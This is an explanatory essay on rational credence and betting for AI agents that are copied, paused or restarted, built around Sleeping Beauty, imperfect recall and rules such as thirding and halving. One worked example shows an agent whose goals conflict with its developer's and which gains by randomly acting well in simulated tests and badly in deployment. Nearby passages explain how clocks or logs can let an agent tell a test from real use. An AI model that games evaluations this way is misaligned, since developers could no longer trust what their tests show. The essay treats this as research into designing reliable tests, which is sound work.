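# Rational betting and consistency for AI agents that are copied, paused or restarted

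## Describe the situation: copies, pauses and restarts as a decision tree

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for instance by writing code, placing orders or answering customers. Its operator can start many copies of it at once, pause it for an hour or a year, or restore it from a saved state, so that it begins again with no memory of what happened after the save. Most rational choice theory assumes that an agent makes its decisions one at a time and remembers them. When an agent doesn't, it is hard to say how probable it should think a claim is, which bets it should accept, and whether something is wrong if two of its copies disagree. Game theorists have written since the 1950s about decision problems with *imperfect recall*, in which an agent has forgotten something it knew or did. Around 2000, philosophers took up a closely related puzzle about a person who wakes without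 knowing what day it is.

A *run* is an agent's activity from a start or restore to the next stop. Parallel copies are separate runs. A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which an operator can restart the agent. The restarted agent has no memory of anything that happened after the save.

### Credence, price and policy

A *credence* is the probability that an agent assigns to a claim, given what it knows now. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 that a certain server will fail tonight, and a ticket pays $1 if the server fails and nothing otherwise. If the ticket costs 30 cents, the agent gains 70 cents with probability 0.3 and loses 30 cents with probability 0.7. Multiplying each amount by its probability and adding the results gives the *expected value* of the bet, here 0.21 − 0.21 = 0. The ticket's *fair price* is therefore 30 cents, so the agent should buy below that price and sell above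 it.

If an agent makes the decision only once, its fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true equals its credence in that claim. This equality is less certain to hold when one program may buy the same ticket several times without knowing it, and much of the dispute about copied and restarted agents starts with this case.

A *policy* is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation the agent can recognise. Two software runs with the same code, memory and input have the same probability of each output, whatever their operator prefers. One can judge a policy *ex ante*, before the first run starts, by the expected value of everything all the runs will do.

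### Sleeping Beauty

The standard model of a run with erased memory is the Sleeping Beauty problem, a thought experiment about a person. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) gave it the form that philosophers now use. Researchers put a volunteer to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Philosophers still disagree about whether, when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3.

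Elga specifies in a footnote that the drug resets Sleeping Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she first fell asleep. He adds that the drug need not exist, since the puzzle requires only that she believes the set-up is as described. Restoring an AI agent from a checkpoint resets its beliefs in exactly this way, so an agent could realistically believe that it is in such a set-up.

Sleeping Beauty is uncertain about how the coin landed and about which waking this is. Learning which waking this is would not always tell her more about what the world is like. If the coin landed tails, her first and second wakings belong to the same world and differ only in where she is in its history. A belief about one's own place in the world is called a *self-locating belief*. People hold such beliefs all the time without trouble. Someone unsure whether it is 1:01 or 1:02, for example, has the same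 credence in heads either way. Sleeping Beauty's position is different because her place in time bears on the coin, which cannot have landed heads if this is the second waking.

### When the same program runs twice

To decide what to do, the agent needs both a credence and a view of what its current choice implies for the choices of its other runs. Two schools of decision theory disagree about what it implies. Suppose one program runs twice, and each run chooses left or right without contact with the other. The owner earns 1 if both choose left, 3 if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. The program, as currently written, chooses left.

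*Causal decision theory* rates an act by what it brings about, with other runs' choices held fixed. A run that reasons this way cannot affect the other run, which will go left. Switching to right would produce a mismatch and earn nothing, so it stays with left. *Evidential decision theory* rates an act by what is likely given that the agent does it. The other run has the same code and faces the same situation, so choosing right is excellent evidence that the other run does too. A run that reasons this way expects 3 from going right, so it switches. If the program had chosen right from the start, neither theory would recommend switching. They disagree only about whether a rational agent can stay with the worse pattern, in which both runs go left.

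Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that the deviation a causal reasoner considers, going right in this run and left in the other, may not correspond to any policy the agent could have adopted before the start, whereas the evidential deviation always does. This could be a reason to prefer the evidential theory, but the causal reasoner can reply that the question now is what this run should do, and this run controls only itself. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) considered two similar assumptions in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. They found some intuitive appeal in each but thought neither was universally valid.

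### Writing the situation as a tree

Game theorists represent this kind of problem as a tree. The tree starts at a single node, the root, and branches through further nodes to end points, each with a payoff. At a *chance node*, an outside process such as a coin toss picks the branch with fixed probabilities. At a *decision node*, the agent picks. An *information set* is a group of decision nodes that the agent cannot tell apart. All nodes in an information set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could use the available actions to distinguish them. The agent knows the whole tree and which information set it is in, but not which node in that set.

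A policy then assigns a probability to each action at each information set. The chance of reaching an end point is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. The policy's ex ante value is the sum of every end point's payoff multiplied by the chance of reaching it.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the method. A developer either tests an agent in a simulation, with probability 4/5, or deploys it straight away. In both settings the agent can act well or badly. If it acts badly in a simulation, the process ends and it gets 0. If it acts well in the first, the developer runs a second, again with probability 4/5, or deploys it. If it acts well in both, the developer deploys it. This agent's goals conflict with the developer's, and in deployment it gets 10 for acting badly and 1 for acting well. It cannot tell simulation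 from deployment. The tree has five decision nodes (two simulations, and deployment after none, one or two of them), and all five lie in one information set.

Let *g* be the probability that the agent acts well. It reaches deployment directly with probability 0.2, after one simulation with probability 0.8 × *g* × 0.2, and after two with probability 0.8 × *g* × 0.8 × *g*. Once there, it expects 10 − 9*g*. The ex ante value is therefore

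(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²) × (10 − 9*g*).

Always acting badly yields 2, always acting well yields 1, and an even mix yields 2.42. This agent does better by randomising because its memory is incomplete. A lone agent that remembers everything never does strictly better by randomising, as Tewolde and colleagues observe in their 2023 paper.

### Imperfect recall and absentmindedness

Later work has kept Piccione and Rubinstein's definitions of perfect and imperfect recall. The agent's experience at a decision node *h*, written exp(*h*), is the list of information sets it has passed through and actions it has taken on the way, ending with the information set that contains *h*. A problem has *perfect recall* if exp(*h*) = exp(*h*′) whenever *h* and *h*′ lie in the same information set. The agent can then reconstruct its own past from its current information set. If the condition fails anywhere,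 the problem has *imperfect recall*.

A problem exhibits *absentmindedness* if the path from the root to some node *h*′ passes through another node *h* in the same information set. The agent at *h*′ has faced this decision before but cannot tell. Absentmindedness is a special case of imperfect recall, because the list at *h*′ is longer than the list at *h*. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the *degree* of absentmindedness as the largest number of nodes from one information set that a single path can cross. The degree is three in the simulation example.

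Imperfect recall without absentmindedness is mere forgetfulness. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two games played by Bob. In the first, Bob submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. He still knows that this is the second decision, so he can follow one rule for submitting and another for confirming. In the second game, Bob is absentminded. He sees a coin lying heads up, may turn it over, and cannot remember whether he has already had his turn, so he has to follow the same rule on both turns.

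Following earlier work by Klaus Ritzberger, *Conditional Recall* (2025) breaks perfect recall into three independent properties: a player never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart. An agent that restarts from a checkpoint can lack all three.

### Four cases that look alike

Copies, restarts and pauses have different decision trees, but they are easy to confuse because in each case the agent may not know what time it is or which instance it is.

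With *parallel copies*, several runs are active at once. Elga discusses such a case in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, and Elga argues that he should be exactly as confident of being the duplicate as of being the original. A tree cannot show two decisions at the same moment, so the modeller places the copies one after another along the path, in any order, and puts them all in one information set. This is harmless as long as no copy observes what another does. Parallel copies then count as absentminded even though no copy has forgotten anything, because the word describes the family of runs considered as one agent. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with an older reading that makes this less strange. In 1957 he described the decision maker as an organisation in which many agents with the same interests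 act on different occasions, and the instructions they carry make up the policy.

*Successive restarts from one checkpoint* produce the same shape of tree, and Sleeping Beauty is the model for them, but the runs now actually happen in sequence. An earlier run can change the world in which a later run wakes up. It can also determine whether a later run happens, as when bad behaviour in a simulation ends the test. Computer poker is an example of such restarts. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) reports that one can reduce the role of luck in comparing two programs by wiping both programs' memories and having them play the same hands again with the roles reversed. Human players cannot erase their memory of a hand, so matches between people and programs have instead used a pair of people in separate rooms.

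In a *pause with memory intact*, the operator saves the agent at the moment of stopping it, so the agent loses no experience. On waking, it may not know whether an hour has passed or a year. In the tree, a chance node sets the length of the pause, and the decision nodes after a short pause and after a long one share an information set. The agent's experience is the same at both nodes, so it has perfect recall. It is uncertain only about a fact outside itself, which ordinary probability can handle. *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness* treats losing one's place in time and forgetting as separate problems, which Sleeping Beauty combines. A pause with memory intact raises only the first.

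*Copies with a distinguishing mark*, such as a serial number or a restart counter, can tell themselves apart. Each mark gets its own information set, and no path crosses the same set twice, so there is no absentmindedness. Imperfect recall may remain, because a run that knows it is number two may not know what number one did. The mark need not reveal the order of the runs. If an operator labels two runs "red" and "blue" at random, the red run does not know whether it came first, but no path contains two red runs.

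Tewolde and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that without absentmindedness, the causal and evidential approaches, each with its matching rule for credences, permit the same policies. Marking the two runs in the left-or-right example removes the absentmindedness, so both theories then permit the pattern in which each run goes left. The result is limited, because their version of evidential decision theory links only choices within one information set. A philosopher with a broader notion of evidence could object that run 1 and run 2 still share nearly all their code, so one run's choice remains good evidence about the other's. The tree does not represent that kind of evidence.

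### The two-cluster example

Most of the arithmetic uses one example. A scheduler sends a job to one of two computing clusters. With probability 0.8 it picks cluster A, where the agent runs once. With probability 0.2 it picks cluster B, where the operator runs the agent ten times. Every run starts from the same checkpoint and sees the same input, so the agent can't tell which cluster it is on or, if it is on B, which of the ten runs it is in. The agent knows the set-up, including the probabilities.

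The root of the tree is a chance node with two branches. Branch A has one decision node. Branch B has ten decisions in a row. If each run has two options, such as accepting or refusing a bet, the number of nodes doubles with each run, from one for the first to 512 for the tenth. B therefore has 1,023 decision nodes, and the whole tree has 1,024. They all belong to the same information set, so a policy is a single number, the probability of accepting, and the degree of absentmindedness is ten.

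Over 1,000 jobs, one would expect about 800 to go to cluster A, producing 800 runs, and about 200 to go to cluster B, producing 2,000 runs. Cluster A therefore gets four-fifths of the jobs but only two-sevenths of the runs. Rival rules for credence differ on which of these proportions a run should use as its credence that it is on cluster A. Sleeping Beauty has the same structure, with two branches of probability 1/2, one containing one waking and the other two.

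The set-up deliberately does not specify payoffs. They depend on the bet each run receives and on *settlement*, meaning how many of the runs' bets are actually paid out in each case.

### Why model software as forgetful

Tewolde and colleagues (2023, 2024) argue that forgetful computer programs are more than a philosopher's invention, even though memory is cheap. Several of their reasons concern quite different engineering situations. They add that forgetting by design is easier to model than human forgetting because it follows known rules.

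The simplest source of imperfect recall is many users deploying the same program. It can be useful to treat all the instances as one agent, though none has the others' information. The 2023 paper gives the example of a system that recommends content on many people's phones and is out of touch with its makers for a day at a time. The makers want to learn what users enjoy, but a policy without randomness shows everyone the same item and teaches them very little, so they want each phone to choose at random. Distributed systems are a second source, because they act at one node without the information they had when they acted at another. But a node may well know which node it is, in which case the system is forgetful but not absentminded.

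Privacy is a third reason, since an operator may want or be obliged to make an agent forget. One of the paper's examples is a driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a serious error. It has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it is not allowed to store information about them.

Simulation is the fourth case. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that if an agent's source code is available, others can run it to see what it will do, though simulating takes resources and it is not obvious that anyone would choose to spend them. Developers and public bodies already test AI agents in artificial environments. Such a test is informative only if the agent cannot tell it from real use. Tewolde and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that this also requires the agent to forget whether it has been in a simulation before. Their example of a test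 that could be told from real use is the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected the test.

These reasons are stronger than another that is often given with them, which is that poker programs use imperfect recall. Builders of these programs have long used it to shrink the game to a size that a computer can solve, and the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on it. But as Jakobsen and colleagues note, the program that plays the resulting strategy remembers the hand perfectly. The forgetting is only in the calculation of the strategy, whereas with copies and restarts the agent itself forgets, which one can check by looking at what each run has access to. The relevance of imperfect recall is therefore easier to show for software than for economics, where Piccione and Rubinstein wrote in 1997 that it still awaited an interesting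 model that explained some phenomenon.

### Where models go wrong

Drawing an information set means making a claim about what a run can find out, and the easiest mistake is to draw it too large. Suppose that in the two-cluster example the runs can read a clock. The job on A starts at noon, and the ten runs on B start on the hour from noon onwards. A run that starts at noon may be on either cluster, but one that starts at three knows it is the fourth run on B. The single information set therefore splits into ten, and every calculation based on the original tree is wrong. A log file, a cache filled by an earlier run or the date on an incoming message can also split an information set.

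Jakobsen and colleagues studied the clock problem in general. In their simplest example, a coin toss decides which of two players goes first, and each player in turn guesses whether she was first. In the game tree, neither can do better than chance. But if the first player moves at time 1 and the second at time 2, a player with a watch can always guess correctly. The paper calls a game *exactly timeable* if one can assign times to its nodes so that later moves get later times and all nodes in an information set get the same time. To test this, one can merge each information set into a single point and look for a loop, which would mean the game is not exactly timeable. A game with an absentminded agent fails this test because the agent's information set leads back to itself, so no fixed timetable can hide a series of restarts from an agent with a clock.

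Random delays help hide the order of moves. In the two-player example, suppose the first move comes at a time drawn uniformly from 1 to *N* − 1 and the second comes one step later. The probability that neither player learns anything about the order from the time is (*N* − 3)/(*N* − 1), or about 98% for *N* = 100. An operator can similarly begin a series of restarts at a random point in a long window. According to the paper, some games would need delays far too long for practical use.

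The opposite mistake is to use a framework that excludes the problem by assumption. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that all players know how many actions have come before, and notes that this rules out absentmindedness. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) uses trees in which no path visits an information set twice, and calls this the Heraclitus property. Both assumptions are reasonable for their purposes, but applying either to an agent that restarts from a checkpoint amounts to giving the agent a counter it does not have. A modeller can make the same error by drawing cluster B as one decision when there are ten, or by letting the third run on B follow a different rule from the seventh.

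In the standard model, the agent makes a fresh, independent random draw each time it visits an information set. If the checkpoint contains the seed of the random number generator, all ten runs on B may draw the same number and act identically, which makes it a different problem with different best policies. Tewolde and colleagues exclude such shared draws in their 2024 paper, arguing that using them to coordinate choices across information sets would amount to a form of memory.

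If an agent has a log that it never opens or cannot interpret, the nodes that the log could distinguish still belong to one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example of a driver who pictures every junction perfectly but cannot work out that he is at the seventeenth. Information sets cannot represent some kinds of uncertainty. For example, a first run might recognise that it is the first, while a later run remains unsure whether it is first or later. Piccione and Rubinstein concluded that modelling this one-sided uncertainty would require a new analytical framework.

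## Assign a credence when a run starts

Philosophers have defended three rules for how confident a run in the two-cluster example should be, when it starts, that it is on cluster A: thirding, halving and double halving. Halving and double halving give the same answer at the start, and thirding gives a different one. The two halving rules give different answers when the run learns something about its place in the series.

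### The three rules

A *world* is one complete path through the tree. P(*w*) is the probability of world *w* before the first run, and *n*(*w*) is the number of runs in *w* that fit what the agent now knows.

*Thirding* weights each world by its probability times its number of fitting runs:

credence in *w* = P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) ÷ the sum of P(*v*) × *n*(*v*) over all worlds *v*.

Under *halving*, the agent starts by ruling out every world with no fitting run and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, regardless of how many fitting runs each has. It then divides each world's probability equally among that world's fitting runs. When it learns more, it rules out the individual runs that don't fit and rescales the probabilities of those that remain.

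*Double halving* starts with the same credences, but when new evidence arrives, the agent goes back to the original probabilities and applies the starting rule again. A world therefore loses credence only if the evidence rules out every run in it.

In the two-cluster example, thirding gives cluster A a weight of 0.8 × 1 and cluster B a weight of 0.2 × 10, so the credence in A is 0.8/2.8. If the run then learns that it is the first, the weights under thirding become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Under halving, B's weight is only 0.02, because its 0.2 was divided among ten runs.

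| Rule | Credence in A at the start | Credence in each run on B | Credence in A after learning "this is the first run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Halving | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Double halving | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues define thirding and double halving for any decision tree, and trace both to Piccione and Rubinstein. Under thirding, the credence in a node is the probability of reaching it divided by the *visit frequency* of its information set, which is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each node in the set. Under double halving, the credence in a whole path is the probability of that path divided by the *reach probability*, which is the chance of entering the information set at least once. In the two-cluster example, the reach probability is 1 and the visit frequency is 2.8. The visit frequency can exceed 1 because it is an expected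 number of visits.

The rules therefore need different inputs. A thirding agent needs the expected number of runs in each world. If it thinks cluster B is equally likely to start five runs or fifteen, it can use the average, ten. A halving agent needs to know only whether there is at least one run.

A thirding agent's credence can also depend on its own policy, in which case it has to know how it tends to act before it can work out where it probably is. For example, the agent that cannot tell simulation from deployment and acts well with probability *g* has a visit frequency of 1 + 0.8*g* + 0.64*g*², of which deployment accounts for 0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*². If it thirds, its credence that it is in deployment is 0.2 if it always acts badly and 0.41 if it always acts well, because acting well gets it through the tests.

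### The case for thirding

Elga argued for thirding in two steps. If Sleeping Beauty learns that the coin landed tails, nothing favours Monday over Tuesday, so she should find them equally likely. If she learns instead that it is Monday, she should find heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers wake her on Monday either way and could toss the coin that night, and an untossed fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are therefore equally likely, so each gets 1/3.

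The same steps work for the clusters. Given that this is the first run, the odds of A to B are 4 to 1. Given B, all ten runs are equally likely, so each of them gets 1 share to A's 4. A therefore has 4 of the 14 shares, which is a credence of about 0.29.

Dividing credence equally among the runs in one world is the less controversial step, and Elga's paper on Dr. Evil defends it. But thirding doesn't require an exactly equal division. Halpern (2004) notes in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* that if Monday with heads and Monday with tails are equally likely, heads can have probability 1/2 only if Tuesday has probability zero, which nobody wants. The argument therefore depends mainly on what Sleeping Beauty should think given that it is Monday.

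A different argument starts from Beauty's evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, observes that the set-up alone supports four combinations equally, heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out heads with Tuesday and leaves the other three equally likely. The same reasoning applies to the clusters if each has ten time slots, of which A uses only one. Each slot on A starts with 0.08 and each slot on B with 0.02. A run that has started can rule out the nine idle slots on A, which leaves 0.08 for A and 0.2 for B. Its credence in A is then 0.08/0.28, again 0.29. On this account, a run does learn something by starting, because it might have been idle.

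A drawback of thirding is that the agent changes its mind predictably. Before the first run its credence in A is 0.8, and it knows that its credence will be 0.29 in every run. In Halpern's extreme version, a coin lands heads with probability 0.99, and Sleeping Beauty wakes once after heads and 9,900 times after tails. She goes to sleep almost certain of heads and wakes up 99% sure of tails, though she knew all along that she would wake.

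This appears to break Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, which holds that if you are certain you will have some credence tomorrow, you should have it today. Elga took Sleeping Beauty to be a counterexample to the principle. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, doubts that there is a real violation, because a critic has to single out Monday's credence and ignore Tuesday's to get one, and Sleeping Beauty cannot tell the two days apart. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, goes further and argues that thirding satisfies the standard principles when the problem is represented correctly. Either way, thirding requires an agent to accept that 0.8 before the start and 0.29 afterwards are both correct.

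### The case for halving

In a 2001 reply to Elga, David Lewis argued that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 when she wakes. She knew on Sunday that she would wake without knowing the day, so she learns nothing new about the coin. If she then learns that it is Monday, ordinary conditioning raises her credence in heads to 2/3, because Monday was certain given heads and had only an even chance given tails.

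That last result is hard to accept when the random draw hasn't happened yet. Suppose the operator does the first run of every job on a neutral machine, and only then makes a random draw that sends the job either to A, where there are no more runs, or to B, where there are nine more. A halving run that learns it is the first will be 98% confident that the draw will come out as A, even though the known chance of A is 80%. Lewis accepted the corresponding result for the coin in Sleeping Beauty. He held that learning it is Monday gives Beauty evidence about the future, and that such evidence can override a known chance. But the operator about to make the draw has no such evidence, and would be wise to keep expecting A 80% of the time.

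Lewis's rule also breaks the Reflection Principle, which is what makes halving attractive. Conitzer points out that Sleeping Beauty knows on Sunday that, however the coin lands, her credence in heads will be 2/3 once she hears on Monday what day it is. He considers this arguably worse than the thirder's violation, because she will know what day it is when she holds that credence.

Halving is also difficult to apply to software, because the agent has to decide which runs to divide a world's probability among. Suppose the operator uses the same checkpoint for 1,000 other jobs, and each run starts before it reads its input. World A then has 1,001 runs, one of them on this job, and world B has 1,010, ten of them on this job. After reading the input, a halving run compares 0.8 × 1/1,001 with 0.2 × 10/1,010, and its credence in A is 0.29, almost exactly the thirding answer. If it had counted the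 input as something it knew when it started, its credence would have been 0.8. It is hard to see why the order in which a program loads a checkpoint and reads a file should matter so much.

### The case for double halving

Double halving assigns heads a credence of 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, so it matches the coin's known chance both times. But its defenders need to explain why learning that it is Monday doesn't raise the credence in heads, even though it rules out one of the tails possibilities and none of the heads ones.

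*Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Nick Bostrom, 2007) proposes a model with these credences and argues that both standard views are mistaken. Bostrom calls the model a hybrid and claims that it only appears to violate conditioning. In his view, an agent that learns its location also changes its location, because it becomes someone who knows that it is Monday, and conditioning has to account for this change. In 2011, Mikaël Cozic instead replaced conditioning with a rule called imaging, which moves the probability of a ruled-out possibility to the nearest one that remains. If a run in the two-cluster example learns that it is the first, imaging moves the 0.18 assigned to the nine later runs on B to the first run on B, and none of it to A.

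Halpern makes Bostrom's distinction more exact by separating the probability of heads given that it is Monday from the probability of heads after learning that it is Monday. Telling them apart requires a model in which Sleeping Beauty might learn the day, so he adds worlds in which the researchers tell her. In those worlds, double halving gives heads 1/2 once she knows it is Monday. If the chance of being told is small, a Sleeping Beauty who hasn't been told also gives heads about 1/2, but her credence in heads given that it is Monday is 2/3. Elga's argument assumes that this conditional credence equals her credence in heads after learning that it is Monday.

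Halpern also proves a theorem in favour of double halving. If an agent's current state always encodes the sequence of different states it has been in, then under double halving its credences about which world is actual change only by conditioning, even if it doesn't know the time. Thirding lacks this property, since it lowers the credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3 without ruling out any world.

### Conitzer's two coins and the irrelevant detail

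The theorem's assumption about memory matters a great deal. In Conitzer's example, Sleeping Beauty is certain to wake on both Monday and Tuesday, and she forgets Monday's waking, as in the standard problem. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They show her how coin one landed on Monday and how coin two landed on Tuesday. The coins look alike, so seeing one doesn't tell her the day. If she wakes and sees heads, how confident should she be that both coins landed the same way?

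The answer seems to be 1/2, since how one fair coin landed has no bearing on whether another matches it. But double halving, which Conitzer calls the Halfer Rule, gives 1/3. Seeing heads rules out only one of the four equally likely worlds, the one with two tails. The other three get 1/3 each, and the coins match in just one of them. By symmetry, seeing tails would also give 1/3, so she knows on Sunday that her credence will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 either way. If the researchers then tell her the day, her credence goes back up to 1/2 whichever day it is, this time with no memory loss in between. Thirding gives 1/2 throughout, because two of the four wakings with heads occur in the world where both coins landed heads.

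The same thing happens when a run sees any random detail. Suppose each run in the two-cluster example also sees a random number, drawn independently for each run. The number is unrelated to the choice of cluster, but it still lowers the credence in A under double halving. World B remains possible if at least one of its ten runs sees that number, which is more likely than world A's single run seeing it. The more values the number can take, the further the credence in A falls.

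| Possible values of the number | Credence in A under double halving |
|---|---|
| 1 (no detail) | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.380 |
| 100 | 0.295 |
| 1,000 | 0.287 |

With enough detail, double halving gives almost the same answer as thirding. Thirding stays at 0.286 in every row, and halving stays at 0.8 if the run divides the probability before it looks at the number. If the checkpoint contains the random seed, all ten runs see the same number and double halving stays at 0.8 too. Halpern's theorem doesn't apply here, because a restarted run keeps no record of the numbers that earlier runs saw.

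In real runs, the agent nearly always sees some detail of this kind, such as a request identifier. A double halver could tell the agent to ignore irrelevant details, but would then need a rule for deciding which details are irrelevant. The two-coin case shows that the obvious approach, conditioning on worlds, doesn't provide one.

Conitzer considers a repair in which the agent treats its current experience as a random pick from all its waking experiences in the actual world. This gives 1/2 in the two-coin case. He then changes the case so that the researchers wake Sleeping Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed heads. The repaired rule then gives 1/3, although she sees the same thing when she wakes. Her credence depends on whether the researchers would have woken her in circumstances she knows she is not in. The repair also implies that, in some cases, two people who have the same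 information and can talk freely should disagree. Conitzer leaves open whether a halver could accept these results.

### Can an agent raise its credence by being copied?

Whether halving or thirding gives more accurate credences depends on whether error is counted per run or per job. Over 1,000 jobs there are about 800 runs on A and 2,000 on B. Let the penalty for each run be the square of the gap between 1 and its credence in the cluster it is really on. If every run has the halver's credence of 0.8 in A, the penalties add up to 1,312. If every run has the thirder's credence of 0.286, they add up to 571, so thirding minimises error per run. Averaging the penalties within each job before adding them up makes a job on B count no more than a job on A. The totals are then 160 for 0.8 and 424 for 0.286, so halving minimises error per job.

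Schwarz argues that averaging is the right method. He asks which update rule an agent should prefer in advance, given that a memory reset may lead it to hold the resulting credence more than once. If the agent cared only about the first waking, it should wake up certain that it is Monday, and would then be badly wrong on Tuesday. So every waking has to count, and the question is whether two wakings in one world should have twice the weight of one.

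He tests this with a case of copying. A machine will scan Fred, destroy him and rebuild him on a moon. If a fair coin lands tails, it will also build a second Fred on another moon. If accuracy is added up over all the Freds, each Fred should wake with the thirder's credence of 2/3 in tails. Schwarz thinks this is wrong, and that the same reasoning has a worse result when applied to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which people constantly split into several successors. Someone undecided about that interpretation would become ever more confident of it just by waiting. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position in the quantum version of the dispute, which is still active.

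The objection is more pressing when an agent can arrange its own copying. Suppose an agent holds a lottery ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and arranges for 10,000 runs to start if the ticket wins and one if it loses. Under thirding, the odds that the ticket has won are 0.001 × 10,000 to 0.999 × 1, so each run starts out 91% confident that it has won.

A thirder can reply that the arrangement doesn't make winning more likely, and that the agent knows this, so its credence in winning is still 0.001 before the draw. Afterwards, 91% is the right credence for a run to have, in the sense that over many such lotteries about 91% of all runs are in worlds where the ticket won. An agent has no reason to make the arrangement unless it values confidence for its own sake.

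The other rules are open to similar tricks. An agent that uses halving can arrange for one run if the ticket wins and 10,000 if it loses. A run that then learns it is the first weighs 0.001 against 0.999/10,000, so it is again 91% confident of winning. Neither arrangement, as described, works against double halving. But if each run in the original arrangement sees a random number between one and a million, double halving also gives about 91%.

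The objection still has some force when the agent is unsure how many copies of it there are. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in a million chance that a stranger is running ten million copies of it with exactly its current input. A thirding run will be about 91% confident that it is one of those copies. Thirding multiplies the probability of a claim by the number of runs the claim implies, so the agent can end up confident in a very improbable claim if that number is large enough. A designer who adopts thirding therefore has to be careful about how the agent estimates the number of its runs, particularly when the estimate comes from someone with an interest in the answer.

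Schwarz himself accepts that Sleeping Beauty's evidence on waking supports 1/3. He suggests that halvers are asking how beliefs should change over time, while thirders are asking what present evidence supports. He also notes that Fred's evidence may differ from hers. When Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can rule out that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, because she would then be asleep. Fred has no such possibility to rule out, because the second Fred never exists if the coin lands heads. This would mean thirding for restarts and halving for copies. For software the distinction is weak, because an unused slot on cluster A could equally well be described as a time when the agent is switched off or as a copy that nobody made.

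### Credence after a pause

All three rules give the same credence when an operator pauses an agent once and resumes it with its memory intact, because each world then contains exactly one moment of resuming. The agent should average over the possible lengths of the pause.

Suppose a server has a 5% chance of failing in each hour that it has been working, and the pause lasted either 0 or 20 hours with equal probability. If there was no pause, the server certainly hasn't failed in the meantime. If the pause lasted 20 hours, the chance that it hasn't failed is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The agent's credence that the server has not yet failed should be

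0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68.

The credence should be the average of the chances of survival across the possible pause lengths. The chance for the average pause of 10 hours is 0.60, which is too low because the chance of survival falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

What the agent sees next is also evidence about the time. If it finds the server working, its credence that there was no pause rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.68, or about 0.74. If it finds that the server has failed, it can be certain that 20 hours have passed.

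Thirding and halving again give different credences if the long pause included an extra restart. Suppose that in the 20-hour case the operator also woke the agent after 10 hours, and then restored it from the original checkpoint. That case now has two wakings, while the other has one. Thirding gives a credence of 0.65 that the server has not yet failed, and halving gives 0.74.

### Agents without a shared clock

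Halpern thinks Sleeping Beauty causes trouble because she doesn't know what time it is, and that her forgetting is incidental. He calls a system *synchronous* if agents always know the time. An agent in a synchronous system can give each moment the probability of the world it belongs to, then condition on the moments it cannot rule out. No two of those moments belong to the same world, so the agent doesn't have to choose between dividing a world's probability among several moments and counting it in full for each. Halpern proves more generally that thirding and halving with equal division agree exactly when every world that remains possible contains the same number of moments that fit the agent's evidence. Dr. Evil knows how many duplicates there are, so the two rules agree in his case and it doesn't help to choose between them.

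An agent can lack a clock without forgetting anything. Suppose a program's state doesn't change while it waits for a message, and the wait lasts one minute with probability 0.8 and ten minutes with probability 0.2. At any point during the wait, the program faces the two-cluster problem with minutes in place of runs. Thirding gives a credence of 0.29 that this is the short wait, and halving gives 0.8.

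Halpern's claim that forgetting is incidental depends partly on his definitions. He ignores immediate repetitions of the same state when he lists what an agent has been through, and leaves Sleeping Beauty's time asleep out of his main model, so she counts as remembering everything. On Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, she is absentminded. Forgetting can also cause trouble for an agent with a perfect clock. Someone who sees a coin land heads and forgets it a year later goes from certainty to 1/2 without any new evidence.

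One of his examples, which he takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who credits it to John Collins, is close to the position of an agent resuming after a pause. A prisoner has two clocks that run perfectly but are an hour apart. He knows that one of them is right, and gives each an even chance. The jailer has tossed a fair coin, and will turn off the lights at midnight if it landed heads. When the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is still on, three equally likely possibilities remain. If the earlier clock is right, it isn't midnight yet and the coin may have landed either way. If the later clock is right, midnight has passed and the coin must have landed tails. His credence in heads should therefore be 1/3. (Halpern's text gives 2/3 at this point, but the cases he lists yield 1/3.)

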